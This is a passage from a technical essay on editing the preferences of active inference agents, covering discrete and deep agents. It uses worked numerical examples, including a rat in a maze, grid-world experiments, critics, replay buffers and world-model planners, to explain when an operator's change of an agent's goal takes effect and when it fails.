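For example, the operator might want the rat to fetch water from the right arm. The rat has never come across water, and its model gives water a probability of 0.01 everywhere, so raising the preference entry for water from 0 to 10, or even to 1,000, changes none of its choices. If a stray observation has left the model with 0.02 for the left arm, an entry of 10 moves the gap by 0.1 nats toward the left, and an entry of 500 moves it by 5, as much as the original difference between cheese and shock. An operator who keeps raising the entry until the rat reacts may therefore send it confidently to the wrong arm.

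Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent predicts. The distinction applies here because the rat could reach the water, but under its own model its actions don't affect whether it finds any. An operator can check for this before an edit by printing the predicted probability of the new outcome under each policy.

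### The right goal in the wrong place

An agent can also be confident in a wrong model. Suppose someone rewires the rat so that the action "left" takes it right and "right" takes it left, while B still has the old meanings. The rat knows the cheese is on the left, chooses "left" and gets a shock. To an observer, the rat seems to prefer shocks. An operator who concludes that C is wrong and swaps its values for cheese and shock will see the rat reach the cheese, because the two errors now cancel. If the rat later learns the correct B, it will go to the shock.

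An error in A can produce the same behavior. If A has the cue pointing away from the cheese, the rat follows the cue into the wrong arm. The operator can tell the two faults apart by comparing the rat's predictions with what happens. If B is wrong, the rat ends up somewhere it didn't predict, whereas if A is wrong, it reaches the arm it predicted but gets a shock there.

Smaller errors weaken an edit without reversing it. If, under B, the rat reaches the arm it chooses with probability $p$ and otherwise ends up in the other arm, the 5-nat gap between the arms becomes $5(2p-1)$. The gap is 4 nats at $p = 0.9$, 1 nat at 0.6 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5, the rat does the opposite of what the edit was meant to make it do.

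### How the goal shapes what the agent learns

An agent that learns B from experience learns mostly about the places its preferences have taken it. The clearest example is the experiment in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, which compared hard and soft preferences on a three-by-three grid. The agents could see their position but had to learn where each move led. They started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. With four directions for each move, there are 256 possible policies. Only six of them succeed, one for each order of two moves right and two moves down.

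Besides hard and soft preferences, the experimenters compared two ways of setting goals over time. Some agents had the same preference distribution at every step, while others had a separate one for each step, so that successive goals marked out a path to the corner. The paper calls the second method goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Goals over time | Result |
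|---|---|---|
| Hard | One for each step | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft | One for each step | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft | The same throughout | A sharp drop in success around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard | The same throughout | Much the same, with a milder drop |

The success rates of 15% and 14.2% for the agents without intermediate goals are better than they look. They appear to measure the share of time steps spent at the goal, and an agent that needs four moves to reach the goal can be there for at most one step in five, or 20%.

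The agents with a goal for each step settled on one route. Those without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes, and they learned more about where moves lead in the rest of the grid. The paper suggests that this might make them more robust if something blocked a path, though the experiment didn't test that.

Nobody edited the preferences during a run either. But the agents with the best record would probably be the worst prepared for a new goal. The grid has 36 combinations of tile and move. A single route uses four of them, and the six successful routes together use twelve. If the operator moved the goal to the bottom left corner, the agent would have to go down twice. One of the six routes begins that way, so an agent that had found all six would have learned those moves. The agents with step-by-step goals usually began by moving right and may hardly have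 tried going down from the start. A new goal that required moving left or up would probably be hard for all of them.

Step-by-step goals also make the edit longer, because the operator has to rewrite the goal for every step. If an agent has hard goals along the route right, right, down, down, and the operator changes only the final goal, to the bottom left corner, the old route still satisfies the first three goals. No plan that ends in the new corner can satisfy more than two of the four, so even an agent with a perfect model would follow the old route for three moves.

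### Why an untried policy can look safe

In the agents without intermediate goals, some failing policies came to score better than the successful ones. The experimenters traced this to risk, the divergence between the states a policy is predicted to reach and the states the agent prefers. The agent had rarely tried the failing policies, so its predictions for them were vague, and a vague prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong state does.

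A world with three states is enough to see the effect. Let the preferred probabilities be 0.98 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other two. Risk is then the expected cost of the predicted states minus the entropy of the prediction, all in nats:

| What the model predicts | Expected cost | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the goal | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Each state equally likely (untried policy) | 3.08 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
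| The goal 40% of the time, otherwise one other state | 2.77 | 0.67 | 2.10 |
| Certainly another state | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The familiar policy in the third row is more likely to reach the goal and has the lower expected cost, but the untried policy still scores better because it gets a larger entropy bonus. The familiar policy would have to reach the goal more than 42% of the time to score better. The effect is stronger with more states. With nine tiles and preferred probabilities of 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each other tile, an untried policy with a one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal scores better than a familiar one that reaches it 44% of the time.

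Over several steps, the untried policy can even have a lower risk than a sure route to the goal. If the preference is the same at every step, an agent heading for the corner misses the goal three times before it arrives. In the nine-tile example, the sure route therefore has a total risk of 13.9 nats, compared with 7.6 for a policy that leaves the agent equally unsure at all four steps. Setting a separate goal for each step removes the problem, because the sure route then meets every goal and its total risk falls to 0.3 nats.

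Two things limited the damage in the experiment. First, the agents' policy probabilities included F, the penalty for explaining observations badly. F was high for unfamiliar policies, which made them less probable. Second, the agents chose the action with the most total probability across all policies. Every successful policy starts by going right or down, so the agents often made a correct move even when the most probable policy was a failing one.

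The paper recommends softer preferences to limit the effect. In its grid, soft preferences rewarded tiles near the goal, which improves the sure route's score on the way there. Softening preferences without rewarding nearby tiles may strengthen the effect. With preferred probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the three-state world, the untried policy has a risk of 0.06 and the sure route 0.69, so the agent would choose the untried policy even though the sure route is certain to succeed.

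### The first decisions after an edit

An edit makes this effect worse because the policies the agent knows best are usually the ones that served the old goal. In the three-state world, an agent that reliably reaches the first state has a risk of 0.02 while that state is the goal. When the operator moves the 0.98 preference to the second state, the risk of the old policy rises to 4.61. The risk of the untried policy stays at 1.98 because that policy gives every state the same predicted probability. With gamma at 1, the untried policy is then about 14 times as probable as the old one. The agent prefers the untried policy even to a known policy that reaches the new goal 40% of the time.

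The agent drops its old behavior at once, before it has found the new goal. It has moved from the behavior it could predict best to the behavior it can predict least, and the operator probably can't predict the new behavior any better. The operator may still take the sudden change as proof that the correction worked.

Edits meant to make an agent safer have the same weakness. Suppose the operator assigns a preferred probability of 0.495 to each of two permitted states and 0.01 to a forbidden one. A familiar policy that ends in the forbidden state one time in five, and otherwise always in the same permitted state, has a risk of 0.98. An untried policy has a lower risk, 0.91, even though under the agent's model it has a one in three chance of ending in the forbidden state.

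An agent that scored policies by expected cost alone would choose the familiar policy in this case. The operator can therefore compute both risk and expected cost before letting the agent act. If an untried policy scores better on risk but not on expected cost, its advantage comes from the agent's uncertainty.

### Models that expect what the agent wants

In the examples so far, the agent's preferences haven't affected its predictions, but in some versions of the theory they do. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that active inference encodes the agent's goal as a desired distribution over observations and builds it into a biased generative model of the future. They point out that if this were the agent's only model, the bias would also distort inferences and predictions that need to be accurate.

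Suppose an arm has cheese 10% of the time and a shock otherwise, and the agent's preferences are 2 for cheese and −3 for a shock. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its preference, then rescaling so that they add up to one, gives a 94% chance of cheese. If the operator swaps the two preferences, the same model predicts a shock with a probability of 99.9%, even though the arm hasn't changed. Editing such an agent's preferences therefore also changes what it expects to happen.

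*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) discusses a related problem called optimistic inference. Some planning methods assume the goal has already been reached and infer which actions led to it. This favors explanations in which chance events went the agent's way, as if the agent could control them. In the simplest case, the method averages $e^C$ over the possible outcomes instead of C. A rat that can stay put and find nothing should enter an arm only if the chance of cheese is above 60%, but an optimistic rat enters at 13%. If the operator raises the preference for cheese from 2 to 4, the thresholds fall to 43% and less than 2%, so even a modest edit can make the optimistic rat enter an arm where cheese is very unlikely.

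Researchers have proposed several ways to keep predictions and preferences apart. Millidge and colleagues give the agent an unbiased model, which it learns from experience, and a temporary copy biased toward its preferences. The agent acts to reduce the divergence between the two. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses the same kind of objective and extends it to the model's parameters. Nuijten and colleagues write the predictive model, the preferences and the terms that produce curiosity as separate factors, and their objective penalizes plans whose predictions depart from the predictive model. In either design, an operator should be able to replace the preferences without changing what the agent has learned about the world, although neither paper tests this.

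In active inference, preferences can be either part of the generative model or outside it, where they enter only through the prior over policies. Parr (2018), a preprint, compares the two formulations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* argues for keeping preferences out of the model and treating them as a separate target. It proves that if a model with preferences has the same observation probabilities and the same inferences about hidden states as the ordinary model, then the agent's preferences over states must equal D, its beliefs about the initial state. A rat that preferred the left arm would have to believe it started there, and changing its preference would change where it thought it was. According to the paper, this problem occurs only in older presentations of the theory. pymdp avoids it because perception doesn't use the preference vector C.

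Sharing only the observation probabilities causes a milder problem, already seen in the noisy maze: some preferences over observations have no counterpart over states. In a formulation that needs both kinds of preference, an agent with a vague A therefore leaves the operator with few valid edits. If each of two observations identifies the right state only 60% of the time, as in the paper's example, the preference for either one has to lie between 40% and 60%. (Some neural agents build the preference into the transition model itself, which the next section covers.)

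### Whether curiosity repairs the model

Agents that learn A and B can fill the gaps in their models by exploring. The novelty terms in expected free energy assign value to this exploration, and an edit to C leaves them intact. In *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, Waldeck (2026) tested such an agent on two grid tasks in which only a planner that learns the model finds the safe route. The agent reached the goal in every episode. Planners without the novelty terms stopped improving or took risky routes.

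This is good evidence that curiosity can improve a poor model, but the preferences stayed the same, and not every active inference agent has this kind of curiosity. Waldeck shows that the novelty terms vanish under a common simplification that treats beliefs about the model's parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations. Millidge and colleagues show that the most direct extension of free energy to future events penalizes information gain instead of rewarding it. Expected free energy encourages exploration only because its definition subtracts the expected information gain. An operator who relies on curiosity after an edit should therefore check that the agent's objective includes it.

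Curiosity about B is also fairly weak. In the three-state world, if the agent starts with a Dirichlet count of 1 for each possible result of a move, it should gain 0.27 nats of information from trying the move once. That is much less than the 2-nat preference for cheese over nothing, and only a quarter of the 1.10 nats by which entropy lowers an untried policy's risk. Most of the pull toward unfamiliar policies therefore comes from this effect on risk, described above, which the experimenters call an "implicit epistemic drive". It leads agents to try these policies and learn where they go. In the grid experiment, some failing policies became less probable again from about episode 160.

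Novelty helps even less when the agent is confidently wrong. After 100 consistent observations of the same move, one more has a novelty value of only about 0.008 nats, so the agent has almost no reason to check. The rewired rat would still discover its error, because acting on it produces surprising results. But if B has a count of 101 for the wrong arm and 1 for the right one, the rat needs 100 contrary observations before its model treats the two arms as equally likely, and if it is looking for cheese, each of those observations is a shock.

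Curiosity also doesn't favor the facts the agent needs to satisfy its new preference. In a large world, the agent may spend a long time learning about places unrelated to the new goal. Wilson and colleagues suggest limiting information-seeking to the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. This would focus its exploration after an edit, but could leave it poorly prepared for that edit. If the rat had never had a preference about water, it would have had no reason to learn where water was until the operator added one.

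Exploration is risky because the agent learns by acting. In the three-by-three grid, a failed episode does no harm and the agent starts again. A hole in the ice or an arm the rat can't leave ends both the episode and the exploration. Switching curiosity off for the first decisions after an edit makes the agent more cautious, but it may then never learn how to reach the new goal.

It is usually safer to let the agent explore before the edit, in a simulation or under supervision. The operator can set the entry for cheese to 0 and leave shock at −3, so that the rat learns its way around while still avoiding the shocks it can predict. After the edit, the operator can at first limit the planner to policies whose outcomes the model predicts with some confidence. If none of those policies leads to the new goal, the agent needs more training on its surroundings, and raising the goal's value in C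 won't help.

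## Deep agents whose networks have absorbed the preference

An agent that sees through a camera or moves a robot arm has too many possible states to list, so neural networks have to replace its A and B arrays. Edits to C still work after this change, because a planner can compare a network's predictions with C as easily as a table's. Editing becomes difficult when a network also replaces the planning. The standard method scores every policy before choosing one, which *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes as a serious obstacle to larger problems. An amortized agent skips this scoring, including the step that uses C.

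An operator therefore needs to know where each deep agent stores its preference and which parts of the agent use it when the agent acts. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) provide a good guide in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. They reviewed eight approaches, often checking the code as well as the paper, and then built their own agents one network at a time. The agents in their review are small and mostly balance poles, climb hills or push shapes around a screen. Newer agents use many of the same parts for harder tasks.

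### A target position that the policy network never sees

In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2017) built one of the earliest of these agents for MountainCar, the hill-climbing task that Shin and colleagues later used. The car starts in a valley at position −0.5 and should reach position 1.0 and stay there. Its engine pushes with a force of at most 0.03, but the slope at position 0 pulls it back with a force of 0.05.

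The agent represents its situation as a list of numbers, the latent state. Champion and colleagues explain that a transition network predicts the next latent state, but the program sets the goal by overwriting the first number in the prediction with the target position and giving it a small variance. A second network, the encoder, infers the actual latent state from the agent's observations, and the program puts the car's current position in the same slot. The training loss includes the divergence between the predicted and inferred states, which grows with the car's distance from the target. If both had a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the divergence would be 112.5 nats at the bottom of the valley and zero at the goal.

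This preference is a single number with an obvious meaning, so it is as easy to read as an entry of C, but the agent doesn't use it to act. A policy network takes the latest latent state from the encoder, whose first slot holds the current position, and outputs a distribution over throttle settings. The target appears only in the training loss. If an operator changes it from 1.0 to −0.5 in a trained agent to keep the car in the valley, the penalty changes immediately, but the car still drives up the hill.

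The operator has to retrain the car before it follows a changed preference. Ueltzhöffer used evolution strategies, which try out a population of agents with slightly different weights and shift the weights in the direction that lowers free energy on average. The method suits an agent that doesn't know the equations of motion, but changing one number means training with a whole population of cars again. Champion and colleagues add that a designer has to find a new slot for the goal in each environment, and that some goals may not fit in one. Their example is Pac-Man, where the agent sees only an image of the game and must eat all the dots while avoiding the ghosts.

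### Preferences in a critic's training target

Two later agents have no target number. Millidge's *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019) replaces the log-probability of an observation with a reward from the environment, partly to allow a fair comparison with reinforcement learning. Van der Himst and Lanillos's *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs* (2020) extends this approach to an agent that sees only images.

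Both agents have a critic and a policy network. For each action in a given state, the critic outputs an estimate $\tilde G$ and the policy network a probability $q(a|s)$. To train the critic, the program takes a recorded step and computes a target $y_t$ for the estimate:

$$y_t = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[\tilde G(s_{t+1},a')\big] + I_t - r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, and $I_t$ is a divergence that measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs about the state. The first term is the critic's own estimate for the next step, averaged over the actions $a'$ that the policy network might choose, and $\lambda$ is a discount of 0.99. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its estimate and this target. The policy network has a different loss:

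$$L_{policy} = D_{KL}\big[q(a_t|s_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(-\gamma\,\tilde G_t)\big]$$

This is zero when the policy network gives each action the probability that the softmax rule would assign to it from the critic's estimates.

The preference appears once in these equations, as $r_t$ in the critic's target, and it affects the policy network only through the critic. To act, Millidge's agent passes the current state through the policy network and samples an action from the output. This step uses the state and the policy network's weights, not the reward or the critic, so deleting the reward function after training would not change the agent's behavior.

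It also has no C to edit. In CartPole, a task that both papers use, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the environment's program gives it a reward of 1 for every step it succeeds. An operator who wants the cart to balance its pole near the left end of the track would have to write a new reward function and train both networks on it. These designs therefore lack one attraction of active inference, which was that an operator could change what the agent pursues without changing its environment.

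These agents perform well on their tasks. Millidge reports results comparable to those of common reinforcement learning methods on CartPole and two harder control tasks. When given the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and motion, van der Himst and Lanillos's agent outperformed a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. When given images instead, the two performed about equally well.

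An operator can also go wrong by updating only one of the two networks. A critic that has fully learned the new preference doesn't affect behavior until the policy network has trained against it. If the operator suspects the policy network and retrains it from scratch with the old critic, it will learn the old preference again.

### How a critic follows an edit, or gets stuck

The rat in the maze illustrates what happens when training continues after an edit. Suppose the rat has read the cue, knows the cheese is on the left, and uses a critic instead of a planner. To keep the signs simple, the critic estimates each arm's value as its negative expected free energy, leaving out the information term. The critic has learned a value of 2 for the left arm and −3 for the right.

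The operator then swaps the preferences for cheese and shock, so a visit to the left arm is now worth −3 and a visit to the right arm is worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit moves the estimate for that arm a tenth of the way toward its new value. After $n$ visits to the left arm, its estimate is $-3 + 5\times0.9^n$.

| Visits to each arm the rat enters | Left arm | Right arm, if the rat visits both | Right arm, if it visits only the left |
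|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −1.65 | −3.00 |
| 6 | −0.34 | −0.66 | −3.00 |
| 7 | −0.61 | −0.39 | −3.00 |
| 20 | −2.39 | 1.39 | −3.00 |

If the rat visits both arms equally often, its estimate for the right arm overtakes its estimate for the left after seven visits to each. But a rat that always enters the arm with the higher estimate never visits the right one. Its estimate for the left arm falls toward −3, the outdated estimate for the right arm, but never below it. After 50 visits the two estimates differ by less than 0.03, and the rat still goes left. It has learned that cheese is now bad, but it would have to get a shock to learn that the shock is now good.

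A planner avoids this because it computes the score of the right arm from the new C without going there.

Random choices can lead the rat into the right arm. If it samples actions by applying the softmax rule directly to the critic's estimates, with gamma at 1, it first enters that arm on about the twelfth trial on average. With gamma at 12, the value Van der Himst and Lanillos used for their image-based agent, the first visit comes on about the 35th trial.

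It also matters whether the operator raises or lowers a preference. Suppose the operator leaves cheese at 2 and raises the shock from −3 to 10. A rat that always takes the arm with the higher estimate never discovers the change, because nothing it experiences has changed. If the operator instead lowers cheese to −10, the left arm's estimate drops below −3 after six visits, and the rat tries the other arm. So it can help to set the old outcome's value below all of the critic's stale estimates. The operator should then restore the intended value, for the same reason that −10 was a bad choice for the overfed rat.

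Unlike the entries in this table, a real critic's estimates share weights, so training on the left arm can also shift the estimate for the right, in either direction. A change in a distant reward also takes time to affect the estimates for earlier moves. Both papers compute the next-step term in the target from a frozen copy of the critic, which van der Himst and Lanillos refresh every 25 steps. If the cheese is four moves from the start, the new preference takes at least three refreshes to affect the estimate for the first move.

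### Old rewards in the replay buffer

These agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, because successive steps are too similar to be good training data on their own. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After an edit to the preferences, the stored rewards still reflect the old preferences.

Van der Himst and Lanillos keep up to 65,536 steps in the buffer and train on batches of 32. If the buffer is full when the operator changes the reward function, only 1.5% of the stored steps have new rewards 1,000 steps later. On average, that is one step with a new reward in every two batches, and the critic still learns the old preference from the other 63.

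Suppose the rat has a buffer like this and the critic's estimate for each arm converges to that arm's average reward in the buffer. If records of both arms are replaced at the same rate, the critic's ranking of the arms flips when half the buffer is new, after 32,768 steps. If the rat enters only the left arm, the estimate for that arm reaches −3 only when all of the arm's old records have been replaced.

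The remedy is to relabel the buffer by recomputing every stored reward from the new preferences. The buffer probably contains some visits to the right arm from early in training, which earned −3 at the time and earn 2 after relabeling. By training on these visits, the critic can learn that the right arm is now the better one before the rat goes back there. Millidge points out that this kind of agent can learn from data collected under a different policy, even a random one, as long as its transition model is accurate.

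Emptying the buffer would be simpler but usually worse, because a critic that loses its record of the right arm can learn only from new visits to the left arm, which is how it got stuck above. A discrete agent doesn't have this problem, since it can recompute everything in its cache of habits.

Relabeling can't supply experience the agent never had, so a rat that has always gone left has no record of going right to relabel. It also works only if the records contain whatever the new preference depends on. In one of the tasks below, the agent loses a point if it takes too long, but a stored image doesn't show how much time has passed.

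### A search that begins with old habits

The agent in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) still plans, using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures one at a time and mostly explores the promising ones. For each simulated step, networks predict what the agent would observe, and the agent compares the prediction with a distribution over preferred observations. This distribution is the agent's C, and the search uses it at every decision.

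A second network, which the paper calls habitual, learns to reproduce the actions the agent has taken in the past. It steers the search in two ways. When the search reaches a state for the first time, it samples the next action from the habitual network. When it returns to a state, it favors actions with a high value of

$$U(s,a) = -\bar G(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q(a|s)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average expected free energy found so far, $Q$ is the habitual network's probability for the action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant.

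The habit prior in a discrete agent adds the same amount to a policy's score however long the agent deliberates. Here an action's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. Suppose $c$ is 1, the network gives the left arm a probability of 0.99 and the search has tried each arm once. The left arm then has an advantage of 0.49, far too small to outweigh an edit worth 5 nats. It would outweigh an edit worth only 0.3 nats at first, but the right arm scores higher once the search has tried the left arm three times.

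The sampling in new states is a bigger problem when the new goal requires several unfamiliar moves in a row. If the habitual network gives each of three moves a probability of 0.05, a simulated path through new states contains all three about once in 8,000 tries. Further rounds improve the odds because the search uses its own scores in states it has already visited. But the search stops when it reaches a maximum number of rounds or when one action has a large enough lead in visit share. If the required lead is small, a few rounds that follow the old habit can end the search before it tries other actions.

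The agent can also save time by acting directly from the habitual network, without a search. In that mode it doesn't read the preference. In Animal-AI, a three-dimensional maze-like environment, the habits may never have come from the preference. Fountas and colleagues collected the training data there with a simple rule of moving toward the greenest pixels. A network trained to copy those actions would have learned to approach green things whatever the agent's C contained.

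Editing this agent's preference may also affect its world model. The agent measures how far the search's choices differ from the habitual network's and, when they differ a lot, increases the variance of its predictions about the next state. Fountas and colleagues intended this as a form of attention, so that the agent learns in detail about situations it has practiced. After an edit, the two sets of choices differ because the preference has changed, even though the world hasn't. The agent's predictions would then become vaguer just when it needs them to find a new route.

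The choice of preferred observations also matters. Fountas and colleagues encode the environment's reward as the preference and test how well their networks reconstruct the reward along with the image. If the preference is simply for high reward, the information about which situations bring reward is in the world model. An operator who wants the agent to move squares to the right corner instead of the left would have no preference entry for corners to edit, and would have to retrain the world model to predict reward in the new location.

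### Imagined rollouts and goals as inputs

The agent by Çatal and colleagues (2020) is probably the easiest in the review to redirect. As Champion and colleagues describe it, the designers first train a world model on a fixed dataset, collected by having the robot act at random or by steering it themselves. When the robot acts, it predicts the results of several action sequences, computes the expected free energy of each and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest value. The robot chooses actions directly from these values, without a policy network, so a new preference should affect its next decision.

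Random data also helps because the robot's knowledge doesn't center on the places an earlier goal took it. Data from a human driver would be narrower. According to Millidge, an earlier agent by Çatal and colleagues (2019) trained a network to approximate expected free energy and chose actions directly from its output. That agent would therefore need retraining after a preference edit, while the same group's robot should follow the edit immediately.

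Mazzaglia and colleagues (2021) specify the goal as an image and train a policy network, or actor, on trajectories simulated by the world model. Replacing the image takes seconds, but if the actor receives only the current state as input, the new image doesn't affect its behavior until it is trained further. Unlike a critic that learns from real steps, the actor can do this training in simulation while the robot stands still. The training still depends on the world model being able to predict how to reach the new goal.

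In Nguyen and colleagues' robot controller, the policy network does take a preference as input, which is the preferred state that the preference network predicts from the goal. A new goal can therefore change the next action, but three design details could keep this from working properly.

The preference network makes several predictions of the next preferred state and averages them, with weights that depend on the goal. This could cause a problem when several routes would satisfy the goal. If one prediction leads around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a new goal that gives them equal weight could produce a preferred state in the middle, where the obstacle is.

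The value network, or critic, doesn't take the preferred state as an input, though the agent's observations may include the goal. If they don't, the network's estimates after the edit still reflect the old goal, and the policy network will learn from those estimates if training continues.

Finally, the policy network's training objective includes a small penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. If the operator changes the goal but keeps the old demonstrations, further training pulls the robot back toward the old movements. The operator can avoid this by removing those demonstrations or by freezing the policy network, but a frozen network cannot learn new movements.

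### When an information term swamps the preference

Retraining on a new preference works only if the preference has some influence on what the agent learns. Champion and colleagues found that it can have almost none. In their task, dSprites, the agent sees an image of a square, an ellipse or a heart. It can move the shape up, down, left or right, and should bring squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent receives a reward that falls with distance from the correct corner, reaching zero in the middle and turning negative toward the wrong corner. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the agent loses a point.

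The agents had a world model and a critic but no policy network, and each was trained for 500,000 iterations. One version of the critic learned to predict reward alone. Another learned to predict expected free energy, defined here as the negative reward plus a divergence between the state the world model predicts and the state the encoder infers afterwards. Three more versions used variants of the divergence term.

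| How the agent picks its action | Critic trained on reward alone | Critic trained with an information term |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated action | Solves the task | Fails in all versions |
| Highest-rated action, with some random moves | Solves the task, and learns faster | Fails in all versions |
| Softmax over the critic's ratings | Fails | Fails in all versions |

With the standard expected free energy, the agent almost always moved down. Champion and colleagues explain that the divergence is small when the agent predicts the result of its action well. Since lower scores are better, the agent favors actions it can predict. The more often it moves down, the better it predicts that move and the less it learns about the others. Down is also the best single action to repeat, because shapes start on the left as often as on the right, so dropping them straight down earns an average reward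 of zero. Repeating any other action forever ends in the penalty for taking too long.

If an operator reversed the preference, so that squares should go right and the other shapes left, and retrained this agent from the beginning, the average reward for moving down would still be zero. The agent would presumably move down again, despite having the opposite preference.

Making the preference stronger may not help much. In a further experiment, the agents trained on reward alone for the first 200,000 iterations, and then the experimenters added a fraction of the information term. Adding even 1% sharply reduced the reward the agents collected. This has much the same effect on the ranking of actions as adding the whole term and making the preference a hundred times stronger.

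The name "information term" is misleading here. The usual expected free energy subtracts the expected information gain, but this agent adds a divergence that is never negative, which penalizes surprise. The targets in Millidge's paper and in van der Himst and Lanillos's paper also add a divergence. Their agents may have worked despite this because a balanced pole is easier to predict than a falling one, so in CartPole the penalty favors the same behavior as the reward.

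But the sign probably isn't the whole explanation. Champion and colleagues tried the same difference between two entropies with both signs, and both variants failed. (One also broke down numerically during training.) They conclude that the right form of the term in deep agents is an open question. Fountas and colleagues, however, report that in a similar task their agents explored more with the information terms and collected about as much reward as without them. Champion and colleagues confirm that this agent solves dSprites, although they had trouble reproducing its results in Animal-AI. So an information term can work alongside a preference, at least in an agent that plans, but an operator can't assume that it does.

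A simple test before editing an agent's preferences is to train two copies of the agent on opposite preferences and compare their behavior. If they behave alike, something other than the preference determines how they act.

### Changing the objective of a trained agent

None of these papers appears to report an experiment in which researchers change the preference of a fully trained agent and record what it does next. The goals change in the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, but the agent trains on those changing goals from the start. What a deep agent does after an edit must therefore mostly be inferred from its design. If the agent acts from a frozen policy network that doesn't take the preference as an input, editing the preference can't change the network's output. For agents that keep training, or that combine search with learned habits, only an experiment can show how long the old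 behavior lasts.

The closest thing to a test of changing a deep agent's preferences while it runs is the dSprites run in which the information term was added after 200,000 iterations. The agents were already learning to collect reward, and they continued training under the new objective. Their behavior followed it, which shows that a critic in training can pick up such a change. The change made their behavior worse, and their earlier experience of collecting reward didn't prevent this. An accidental change to the training target could presumably undo a good preference in the same way.

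In the same study, Champion and colleagues compared the internal activity of the reward-only agent with that of the agent trained on expected free energy, using the versions that always took the highest-rated action. Most layers were very similar. The main differences were in the last layer of the critic and in the layers that estimate uncertainty. An operator might therefore be able to correct such an agent by retraining only the end of the critic, which would be much quicker than starting again. But both agents had the same reward, so the comparison doesn't show where agents with different preferences would differ, and similar activity in a layer doesn't guarantee that a new last layer could use it.

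Retraining would also start from a weak world model. The agent that solved dSprites predicted the shapes' movement less well than an agent that had acted at random and learned only to predict. Champion and colleagues suggest that pursuing reward left the first agent's data with too little variety. An operator who wants to be able to correct such an agent later could have it act at random and save the data before training it on any preference. If the preference changes, the saved images and actions stay valid and only the rewards need relabeling.

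## Designs that let a learned agent follow a changed preference

Saved random data makes retraining faster, but the operator still has to retrain. A designer can avoid some or all of that work by having the agent consult its current preference each time it acts. Six designs do this, and they differ mainly in how much of each decision still comes from earlier training.

### Planning over a learned world model

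Like the robot of Çatal and colleagues, an agent can plan at every step with a learned world model and no policy network. Many recent world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. In a JEPA, an encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor network estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. Training these networks doesn't require a goal. To act, the agent goes through four steps:

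1. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal.
2. It proposes many action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead.
3. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted embeddings and the goal's embedding.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks again and starts over.

A new goal image therefore affects the next decision without any training. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, show how this relates to active inference. If the agent's preference is a bell curve around the goal's embedding $z_g$, with width $\sigma_g$, then

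$$\ln P_C(o) = -\frac{\|z-z_g\|^2}{2\sigma_g^2} + \text{constant}$$

where $z$ is the embedding of observation $o$. The goal embedding and the width together do the job of C, and a smaller width has the same effect as scaling up the preference vector.

The paper's main results concern SIGReg, a training method that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. It proves that if SIGReg succeeds and a standard assumption about noise holds, the squared distance exactly matches the corresponding term of expected free energy. With an older method, VICReg, some directions can count more than others. The paper contains no experiments, but it lists five predictions for later work to test, including that SIGReg agents will be better at telling nearby goals apart.

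Arnez and Gomez-Villa also compare planning with an amortized policy network that takes the current embedding and the goal's embedding as inputs. The network chooses an action in one pass, whereas planning takes thousands of model evaluations per step. They treat the network as a habit prior, which a pure planner lacks. Unlike E, this habit prior can change with the goal. They prove that a perfectly trained network would choose actions with the right probabilities, but leave open how close a real network can get. The proof also doesn't show that a network trained on some goals will follow a different one.

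For an operator who expects to change the goal, planning is the safer of the two, but it can fail in several ways:

- Distances between embeddings may not match distances in the world. Arnez and Gomez-Villa say that they do so only if the training data cover the agent's surroundings broadly.
- Distance is the same in both directions, but travel may not be. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may send the rat into an arm it can't leave because the arm is close to the goal.
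- Prediction errors can grow. If each step can amplify an error by 20%, an error in the first step can be five times as large nine steps later. Replanning after every action keeps the agent's starting point accurate, but the scores still depend on the long prediction.
- A single goal embedding can't express "anywhere except the shock". The designer would have to add a penalty to the score.

### A policy network that starts the planner

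Planning takes less computation if a trained network provides the starting point. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes such an agent, which uses reward in place of expected free energy. At each step, its policy network and learned world model produce a proposal for a sequence of seven actions, with an average and a spread for each action. The planner draws 500 sequences from this proposal, predicts the reward of each, shifts the proposal toward the better ones and repeats. The agent then carries out the first action.

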